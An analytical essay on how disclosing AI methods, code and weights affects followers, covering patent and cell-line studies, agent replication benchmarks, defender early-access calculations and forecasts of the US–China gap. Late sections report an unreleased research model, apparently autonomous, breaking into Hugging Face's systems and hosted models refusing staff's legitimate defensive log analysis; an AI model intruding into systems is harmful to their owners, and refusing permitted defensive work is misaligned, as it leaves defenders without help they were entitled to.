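Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes trends that both groups share, such as improving tools. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

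A US patent law provides the largest such test. Before the law took effect, the patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. For applications filed on or after 29 November 2000, the office had to publish them after 18 months unless the applicant gave up foreign protection. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, warning that it would harm inventors.

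Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 US applications with applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the patent office had always published after 18 months. Each invention therefore served as its own control. After the law changed:

- US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years.
- The average wait for the first, third, fifth and seventh citations fell by 25% to 29%.
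- Applicants abandoned fewer applications, and very similar patents overlapped less.
- Patents in related but more distant areas overlapped more.
- Firms raised their research spending by 4% for every 16 months or so by which the law brought forward the publication of their patents.

Hegde and colleagues estimated in the working paper that the law brought publication forward by about two years, then revised this to about one and a half in the 2023 journal version. They consider their estimates conservative because anyone could already read the European versions. The effects were larger in fields where more applicants opted out of early publication, presumably because secrecy was more valuable there.

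*Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* examines the same law's effect on biomedical licensing and finds that deals came about 10 months sooner on average. If the law brought publication forward by 18 to 24 months in that industry too, licensing sped up by roughly half as many months as publication did.

A patent application resembles a method paper because US law requires it to be detailed enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. If a published method cut a one-year AI lag by the same 25% to 29%, followers would save three to three and a half months, but there is no particular reason to expect the same percentage. An AI paper should be more useful to followers than a patent, because they can usually apply its ideas freely, while a patent's owner can stop others from copying the invention or charge them for it. But an inventor who reads a patent may be able to act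 on it at once, while an AI developer may have to raise millions of dollars for a training run.

The fall in overlap between very similar patents also suggests that publication doesn't always encourage copying. Inventors who saw that someone else had already had their idea apparently worked on something different. AI companies may likewise build on a rival's paper instead of repeating the work, which would fit with the rarity of strict GPT-3 replications.

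Releasing weights, or code and data, goes further than describing a method, because it gives followers something they would otherwise have to make. Biologists also need more than a description when an experiment depends on a particular cell line or microorganism. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) studied what happened when such materials moved into a central public collection. It used transfers that happened for reasons unrelated to the materials, because important discoveries are more likely to end up in the collection, which would make a simple comparison of materials inside and outside it misleading.

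MIT News' *How research goes viral* gives the main results. Furman and Stern studied 108 articles whose materials had suddenly moved from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection. They compared these with 108 similar articles whose materials were as accessible as before. Citations to the first group rose by between 57% and 135%. The gain was 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones. Furman and Stern also reported in the 2006 version of the paper that the effect grew over time.

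These gains are much larger than those from publishing patents earlier, but the studies counted citations in different kinds of document, and the patent law changed only the date of publication. The articles' methods were already public, so the extra citations came from access to the materials and trust in them. Trust mattered because dozens of supposedly different cell lines had turned out to be contaminated with the same cells. Model weights don't have quite this problem, because anyone who downloads them can run the model and check its scores. The training data and code that most open-weight developers leave out are a closer parallel to the materials.

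A cell line is also cheap to grow and use, while running a large model takes expensive hardware. Citations measure how much researchers use something, and many people can use a model's weights without getting any closer to training a better one.

### Wartime secrecy

Publishing less has also had measurable effects. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep secret about 11,200 patent applications on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. Publication of these applications was therefore delayed by about two and a half years for those from 1940 or 1941, but hardly at all for those from 1945.

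Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference in duration because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy orders rather than choosing at random. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year, then checked whether the gap between them depended on how long the secrecy lasted.

Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The shorter secrecy also led to about 1.65 times as many citations in total. The difference appeared mainly in patents filed three to four years after the original and then faded, so other inventors eventually returned to these subjects. Because patent citations were recorded only from 1947, the data miss some of the earliest follow-on work.

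The orders seem to have kept the information secret. Before 1945, new technical terms from the titles of secret patents were no more common in published patents and books than other new terms. They then became much more common. Secrecy also harmed the inventors. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

Secrecy orders resemble an AI company's decision to keep a model entirely internal, or Anthropic's and OpenAI's decision to withhold the cryptographic weaknesses they found in December 2026. But the orders restricted much more than information. An inventor under an order had no patent and often nothing to sell, so some follow-on work may have stopped because it was no longer profitable. AI companies that hide their methods usually still sell the model, which gives rivals a reason to catch up and something to study.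 Anthropic and OpenAI also announced that the weaknesses existed, which a wartime inventor under an order could not have done.

There was no measurable effect on patents from firms with wartime research contracts. These firms could ask for permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Sharing with a vetted group may therefore preserve some of the benefits of openness. But these firms also had a government customer, which could explain the result just as well.

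Together, the patent and biology studies are good evidence that disclosure has some effect, but they also give reasons to doubt that hiding a method delays followers for long. None of them measures how long a competitor took to build an equally good product, so they can't supply the figures missing from the GPT-3 and o1 comparison.

### Rebuilding results from a paper

AI agents make a more direct experiment possible. Researchers can give the same agent different amounts of information about the same result, which they could never do with rival companies.

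Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, did this with a public competition to train a small GPT-2 model as quickly as possible. By May 2025, competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of 19 tasks, an agent started from one record-holder's code and tried to match the next record. The score was the fraction of the improvement it recovered:

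(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes and the new one 8, an agent that got down to 9.2 would score 40%.

Without any description of the improvement, every agent averaged below 20%. Pseudocode raised the best-performing model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to about 40%. A prose description helped much less, with scores of 16% to 26%, and a short imitation of a research paper gave 12% to 25%. Supplying all three produced the highest score, 46%, but in most setups o3-mini did worse with the extra text than with pseudocode alone. DeepSeek's R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs.

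For these agents, the amount of text mattered less than how directly they could turn it into code. This fits with how quickly biologists rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its pseudocode. But the agents are now old, and a stronger one might get as much from a prose description as o3-mini got from pseudocode.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 complete papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without using the original code. It divided the task into 8,316 requirements, developed with the papers' authors, so that agents could earn partial credit. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

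The newest results come from *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), which selected 100 papers from a 2025 conference and sorted them by what their authors had released. Each agent had to reproduce one central result, using the paper, any released material and a fixed amount of chip time.

| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
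| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 15% |

The large difference between the top and bottom rows is only partly an effect of disclosure. The papers' authors chose what to release, as AI companies do, and papers without code may describe methods that are harder to reproduce. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell from 41% with everything available to 12% without code.

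Lack of compute explains few of the failures, since unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their chip budget on average. The agents' most common mistake was to write their own version of a method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Human researchers can also fail because they don't have the code. In an earlier project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code.

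The best agents of late 2026 would probably beat these figures, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. Their runs cost $12.21 each on average, or $66 per successful reproduction. At that price, a follower could try every promising paper from a conference and have its staff look only at the successful reproductions.

Agents can also be trained specifically to replicate research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) built 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an agent had to recreate a graph removed from a paper by running the experiment. The agent had one hour and a seventh of a chip, so it often had to design a smaller version of the original experiment.

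Falck and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, to plan the work and hand the programming to GPT-5.5. Faraday scored higher than both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields that it hadn't trained on. Its average lead on the scientific tasks was only 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Since GPT-5.5 wrote the code in both cases, the gain over GPT-5.5 alone came from better decisions about what to build and test, and a paper leaves those decisions to its readers.

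If agents keep improving at writing code from papers, a method paper will be nearly as useful to a follower as the code, and withholding code will delay others less. Cottier estimates that having GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months. An agent that could write such code in a day would save most of that time.

The computing power needed for the training run is a separate matter. Salunkhe and colleagues chose only results that needed at most 96 hours on a single H100 chip. The agents made 48 attempts at the most demanding of these results and reproduced only one. DeepSeek's main round of reinforcement learning for R1 took about 100,000 chip-hours, roughly a thousand times the 96-hour limit, not counting the training of its base model.

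## What the evidence implies for publication policy

A developer with a new capability can publish it at once, publish it later, share it with selected users first, offer it only through its own servers, or keep it internal. A regulator can require some of these choices and forbid others. The evidence so far suggests that disclosure helps followers but training costs matter more, and nobody can say how many months a particular choice would delay a rival. Policy also depends on whom the choice delays. Withholding a model's weights may hardly slow a company that can train its own model, but it can stop a hospital or a small-time criminal for a year or more.

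### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Researchers who find a flaw in a computer program usually warn its maker, wait a while and then publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why this tends to improve security. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy would have protected little.

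Many harms from AI have no such patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which society can't easily change. Software that detects AI output helps only to a limited extent. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, not benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth.

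Their reasoning also separates two kinds of discovery from 2026. When Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker could fix it, so the case for telling the maker was strong. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December may be more like a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003, which had no cheap remedy because building owners would have had to replace their locks by hand. If replacing the affected cryptography is similarly slow, the two companies had good reason to withhold their methods.

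Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight mostly helps strong research groups, code helps weaker ones, and weights help people who can't afford a training run. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 fit this pattern, since he thought the training code would have saved EleutherAI much more time than Meta. A developer should therefore guard its ideas if it is mainly worried about rival companies, and its weights if it is worried about amateurs.

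### Whether other people's releases should count

Advocates of open weights argue that critics often blame a model for risks that already existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with web searches, closed models or older software. A full assessment has six steps:

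1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they checked were incomplete. In their own analysis, open-weight models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but a lot from fake sexual images of real people.

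The first of those judgements is now out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used open-weight models to find software flaws automatically. By August 2026 GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. This doesn't undermine their method, because they had expected such risks to change as models improved. The method also supports openness less for the most advanced models, because a release adds more risk the further the model is ahead of anything people can already download.

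Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with part of this approach. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the arguments that someone else will soon publish the same thing or that a paper adds little to existing literature. Otherwise, each developer could truthfully say that its release adds little to the previous one, and many small steps could add up to a large risk that nobody had approved.

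A developer that withholds something people can already download protects almost nobody. In deciding what to withhold, it can reasonably take into account what is already public, since nobody can recall it, but give much less weight to what rivals might publish later. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gives some support for the lower weight, because several teams followed its example and held back their own models. Others did not, so a developer can't count on rivals copying its restraint.

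### Racing, and which details to guard

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considered much more advanced AI than existed then. He argued that if every developer had the same algorithms, only compute and data would separate them, so more of them would be close to the front at the end of the race to build it. Suppose that making such a system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead could do it only by letting a less careful rival overtake it. Safety measures that make a system slower or less capable create the same problem.

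The measured gaps suggest that secrecy about methods doesn't by itself give a company a six-month lead. The leading companies already hide most of their methods, yet they are sometimes only a month or two apart, and open-weight models have followed about four months behind on average. Without secrecy the gaps might be even shorter. Still, a company that wanted to pause for six months would probably need its rivals to pause too, through an agreement or a law.

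Bostrom favoured partial openness over complete secrecy, partly because openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Under partial openness, outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A developer can allow this and still keep its training method private.

After studying the models that followed GPT-3, Cottier thought it more important for leading developers to be careful with their new methods than to prevent others from publishing weights more than a year later. In the cases he studied, companies usually kept their weights private but almost always published the model's design and training settings. He suspected that they published these details to make their results credible and to attract researchers, who want a public record of their work.

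His priority makes sense for slowing the development of more advanced models, because the leaders have moved on by the time such weights appear. It makes less sense for preventing misuse, because someone who could never train a model gains a great deal from a year-old one and nothing from a list of training settings.

### Giving defenders a head start

Sharing a model with selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is meant to give them time to fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Commey calculates when this works, again assuming that each group finds a substitute for a restricted model at a constant rate, whether by building one, stealing one, buying access through a reseller or waiting for someone else's release. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for capable adversaries, such as governments and organised criminals, and 0.70 a year for ordinary defenders,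 which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At these rates, the adversaries get a substitute first about 58% of the time.

Selected defenders have the model from the start, but this protects no one until they have found the flaws, written and tested patches, and installed them. Suppose they finish at a constant rate μ, the adversary finds a substitute at rate λ, and the developer releases the model to everyone at time τ. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release.

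The probability density for the defenders finishing at time *t* is μ*e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup>, and the chance that the adversary still has no substitute is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>τ</sup> μ*e*<sup>−(μ+λ)*t*</sup> d*t* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ+λ)τ</sup>)

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversary if there were no deadline. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

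Take defenders who need six months on average (μ = 2), an adversary at the baseline rate (λ = 0.95) and a half-year window (τ = 0.5). The fraction is 2/2.95, or 0.678, and the term in brackets is 1 − *e*<sup>−1.475</sup>, or 0.771. Their product is about 52%, so the head start fails almost half the time. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Case | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
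| Half-year window, as above | 52% |
| One-year window | 64% |
| No public release at all | 68% |
| Defenders need three months on average | 74% |
| Adversary needs six months on average | 43% |

In this example, doubling defenders' speed helps more than doubling the window or even never releasing the model. A developer that offers early access should therefore also choose recipients who can act quickly, pay for patches and help organisations install them. In July 2026, the White House announced a step in this direction, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that checks and prioritises flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone had fixed the flaws.

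### How far to trust the model

The formula depends on several strong assumptions: that the developer keeps to its schedule, that none of the selected defenders leaks the model, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. The 52% also describes a single representative defender, but an attacker may need only one organisation that hasn't installed the patch.

A constant rate means that an adversary is as likely to succeed in the first week as in any later week, provided it hasn't already succeeded. That is plausible for theft or for buying access through a reseller. An adversary that has to train its own model can't finish in the first week, so the formula understates the value of a short window against that kind of adversary.

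The model also treats attackers' and defenders' waits for a substitute as independent. But when a company such as Moonshot or Zhipu AI publishes a strong model's weights, both groups can download them on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, attackers have much less of a speed advantage than the baseline suggests, which weakens the argument that restriction mainly delays defenders.

Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. Researchers have measured release dates, the lag between open-weight and closed models on cyber tests, and the price of running some models. None of these is the time that a particular adversary needs to get a substitute. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured:

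- how long capable adversaries take to find an adequate substitute;
- how long defenders take, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders need to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers could act only if the model were public, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders, and how cheap attack is compared with defence;
- how often a hosted model blocks legitimate defensive work.

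The fourth item could reverse the policy. At the baseline rates, capable adversaries gain only 39% of the model's usefulness one year after an immediate release, because by then they would probably have had a substitute anyway. Ordinary defenders gain 50%, and opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly 100%. Whether release helps on balance therefore depends heavily on how many opportunists there are and what they can do.

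Commey's full comparison adds estimates of the benefits and harms under four policies. With the baseline numbers, early access for defenders followed by public release ranked slightly ahead of immediately releasing weights with safeguards. Hosted or restricted access came third, and releasing weights with minimal restrictions came last. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards did best most often, in 44% of them. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. Permanent restriction did best in 8% of combinations when the inputs varied only a little and in 32% when they varied widely, so the ranking mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions.

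An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on the last of the unmeasured quantities. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted frontier models. The models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept sensitive records inside the company. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own for such emergencies. One case can't show how often hosted models block defensive work, but it is evidence against assuming that hosting a model never hinders defenders.

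The same incident shows that withholding a model stops outsiders from using it but doesn't stop the model itself from causing damage. OpenAI's investigation found that one of its own research models, which it had never released and was testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. The issue has since become more pressing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

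### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers have become more careful about disclosing their methods, as Cottier recommended, though mostly for commercial reasons. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). Iris.ai's chief executive, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules.

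A six-month embargo delays followers by at most six months, and by less if they learn the idea from departing staff or discover it themselves. In the patent studies, biomedical licensing moved earlier by roughly half as many months as publication did. If AI research responded similarly, the embargo would delay followers by about three months, but that comparison is very loose.

Many smaller AI companies publish almost nothing. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues examined all 317 private AI companies that were worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. Over half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper, according to the Chinese news article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026). OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of the citations to the companies' work, but only eight of its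 roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because peer review is slow. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results. AI companies have less reason to publish than drug companies, which can protect a published discovery with a patent. Google published the Transformer design in 2017 and patented parts of it, but nobody paid Google for it, according to one researcher.

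Developers have also restricted access to their models' reasoning and sometimes to the models themselves. OpenAI and Google hide the raw chains of thought that helped followers train reasoning models. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

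Chinese developers still publish weights, but now often after a short delay. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, and Zhipu AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Under Commey's formula, defenders who need six months on average to prepare have a 6% chance of finishing within eleven days and a 7% chance within two weeks. Such delays may be long enough for developers to test safeguards or earn money from hosted access, but they are too short for most organisations to prepare.

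### Outside scrutiny and the concentration of power

Critics of secrecy say that outsiders can't check a company's claims about a system they can't examine. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes three problems for researchers who rely on hosted models. The company may change the model without saying so. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and their accuracy at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Hidden instructions and filters may cause behaviour that researchers attribute to the model. Researchers also often can't see the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, which they need to judge its confidence.

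Access to the weights solves most of these problems, because researchers can keep a fixed copy and run it without the company's additions. Explaining why a model behaves as it does may also require its training data. But scrutiny doesn't always require public release. A company could keep old versions available, let researchers choose the exact version they test, and give selected researchers the weights under supervision. Such arrangements work only if the company can't choose its critics or edit their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, citing trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

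Companies can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither kind of paper would necessarily tell a rival how to train a better model. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its full safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that the full report seemed to appear months after the full version of the model, and that British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google said that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model.

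A regulator could address much of this by requiring developers to publish safety information (test results, known failures and incidents) before release, while letting them keep their architecture, data and training settings private. Test results also show rivals what is possible, as o1's did. But developers nearly always publish their best scores anyway, so also requiring the worst ones would give rivals little extra help.

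The objection about power is harder to answer. A company that hosts the only copy of a model decides who may use it, what it will refuse to do and when to withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let more people make those decisions and reduce the risk of many products failing together because they depend on one model. Commey adds that a company profits from restricting access whether or not this improves security, so it may restrict more than is good for society. A company can also restrict too little, by releasing weights to weaken a competitor while other people suffer the misuse.

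Open weights spread power only among people who can run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which most small organisations don't have, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the chip and computing markets. Publishing methods has the same limitation. A government mainly worried about concentration could therefore do more by funding shared computing for universities and small companies than by requiring developers to publish their methods.

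## Forecasting the gap between leading and following developers

A government that wants to slow AI development, or to prepare for new cyber capabilities, needs to know how far behind following developers will be in a year or two. The simplest forecast is that the gap will equal its past average. For Chinese models since 2023, that average is seven months. But Epoch AI gives a range of four to 14 months, so a forecast of seven could have been wrong by a factor of two.

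The average also comes from a period when leaders sold access to nearly all their best models and hid most of their methods, and followers could rent advanced chips abroad. Extending it assumes that access, disclosure and compute will stay as they were, but all three began to change in 2026. Forecasting the effect of such changes requires knowing how much of a follower's progress comes from its own research and how much from the leader.

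### A simple model of catching up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates these two sources of progress in a November 2026 paper on agreements to pause AI, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). A simplified version is enough to show why the split matters. Let one unit of capability be a month of the leader's normal progress, so that the leader gains one unit a month. The follower gains *a* units a month from its own research. It also closes a share *s* of the gap, *G*, each month by learning from the leader's papers, former staff and model outputs. A follower that is far behind has more to learn, so this second source grows with the gap:

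follower's progress per month = *a* + *sG*

growth of the gap per month = 1 − *a* − *sG*

As an illustration, let *a* be 0.4 and *s* be 0.1. A follower two months behind gains 0.6 units a month and falls further back, while one that is ten months behind gains 1.4 and catches up. The gap settles where the follower gains exactly one unit a month:

*G* = (1 − *a*) / *s* = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 months

If a policy halves *s*, the gap eventually doubles from 6 to 12 months. After a year it has reached only 8.7 months, so measurements taken in the first year would miss more than half of the effect.

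Now suppose the leader stops when the gap is six months. The follower starts out gaining one unit a month, but it has less left to learn as it gets closer, and its speed falls toward 0.4. It catches up after

ln(1 + *sG*/*a*) / *s* = 10 × ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months

A leader that stops advancing therefore stays ahead for longer than the measured lag suggests. The extra time depends on the split between the follower's two sources of progress, and many different splits produce the same six-month lag.

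| Own research (*a*) | Share of gap closed monthly (*s*) | Progress that comes from the leader | Time to catch a stopped leader | Gap one year after all learning from the leader ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 30% | 7.1 months | 9.6 months |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 60% | 9.2 months | 13.2 months |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 80% | 12.1 months | 15.6 months |

### The gap during a slowdown

In 2026, several technology leaders called for "pacing", or deliberately running frontier research below full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the US through means such as distillation, espionage, smuggled chips and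 help from American models.

The simple model supports their argument. If the leader slows to half speed, a follower with *a* = 0.4 gets to within one unit but never overtakes, while a follower with *a* = 0.7 and the same initial lag overtakes after about 18 months. However, the division into homegrown and US-derived capabilities doesn't quite match the one in the model. Smuggled chips come from the US, but they speed up a follower's own research and remain just as useful once the gap has closed.

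Gan's full model covers a future period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months and better AI makes research faster. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Together they imply that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader.

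Nobody has measured that share. In a version with constant research speeds, assuming a lag of four months instead of six raises it to 94%, and assuming eight months lowers it to 58%.

The paper's main result is that a pause becomes harder to maintain even if both sides comply. Each side keeps adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up faster the later it started:

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up |
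|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

As catch-up time declines, the other side has less time to detect the work and respond, so both sides have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. These dates depend on how much Gan assumed each country gains from cooperating, so the decline in catch-up time is a more useful result than any particular date.

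The follower in Gan's model is also surprisingly weak. At the same level of capability, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which is what it could achieve with 1.7% of the leader's compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast, which puts the follower at about 53% of the leader's speed. In Gan's model, a follower at 42% catches up in 7.6 months and one at 71% in 6.0 months, so Parrack's figure implies roughly seven months instead of 12.

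The same disagreement affects how far a leader could slow down. In Gan's calibration, a leader that normally spends half its compute on research can cut that share to 0.86% and still stay ahead. Repeating the calculation with Parrack's ratio gives about 14%. Parrack still thinks the US could slow down without falling behind, because its larger stock of chips would let it match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. But a country that trusted the 0.86% figure could slow down far too much.

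### How much different changes would matter

The next table starts with the simple model's follower six months behind the leader and applies some changes to that follower. It assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan does and as Parrack's figures imply.

| Change | Lag after one year | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's compute halves, slowing only its own research | 6.8 months | 7.2 months |
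| Follower's compute halves, also slowing how fast it learns from the leader | 8.4 months | 10.1 months |
| Follower learns from the leader half as fast | 8.7 months | 12.0 months |
| Leader keeps its newest three months of progress private | 8.1 months | 9.0 months |
| Leader's research doubles in speed and the follower's doesn't | 6.5 months | 8.0 months |

These figures are only as reliable as the assumed values of *a* and *s*, but they show that most changes take more than a year to have their full effect. A chip shortage also matters much more if it slows learning from the leader. It probably would, because followers need chips to test the leader's methods and train on its outputs.

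### The compute difference

More compute for the leader widens the gap. Parrack puts the American lead in AI compute at nine to one, while Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, puts it at about seven to one. Spending plans suggest this lead will persist. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. These budgets also pay for serving customers, so they overstate the difference in research spending.

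National totals also exaggerate the advantage of any one American company, because several companies split the American total. If China pooled its chips in a single project and the US did not, the gap between the two countries' leading projects would shrink.

A large compute advantage has so far produced a gap of only months. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* suggests this is because export controls affect a whole industry more than they affect a single training run. A company with few chips can still concentrate them on one important model, though it has fewer left for experiments and customers.

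Epoch AI considered whether followers could make up for a shortage of chips by having better ideas. Scarcity might push them to take risks on unusual, efficient methods. But testing ideas also takes compute, and Google and OpenAI had plenty of it when they developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. The richer companies also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

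Epoch guessed in April 2026 that the overall compute gap had not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap had been fairly steady. It thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because American companies were building huge data centres while export controls limited Chinese ones. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. China could eventually catch up in making chips.

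Forecasters who agree that compute matters still disagree about whether China will catch up with the United States. The AI Futures Project published a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never fully catches up, even by stealing secrets and model weights. ChinaTalk predicts, in the title of a piece, that Chinese models will match American ones.

### The November 2026 chip rule

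Chinese companies had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule should widen the gap if the government enforces it.

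There is some evidence that followers relied on such chips. In July, the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Nvidia's chief executive disputed this, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot's own expectations are more informative. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

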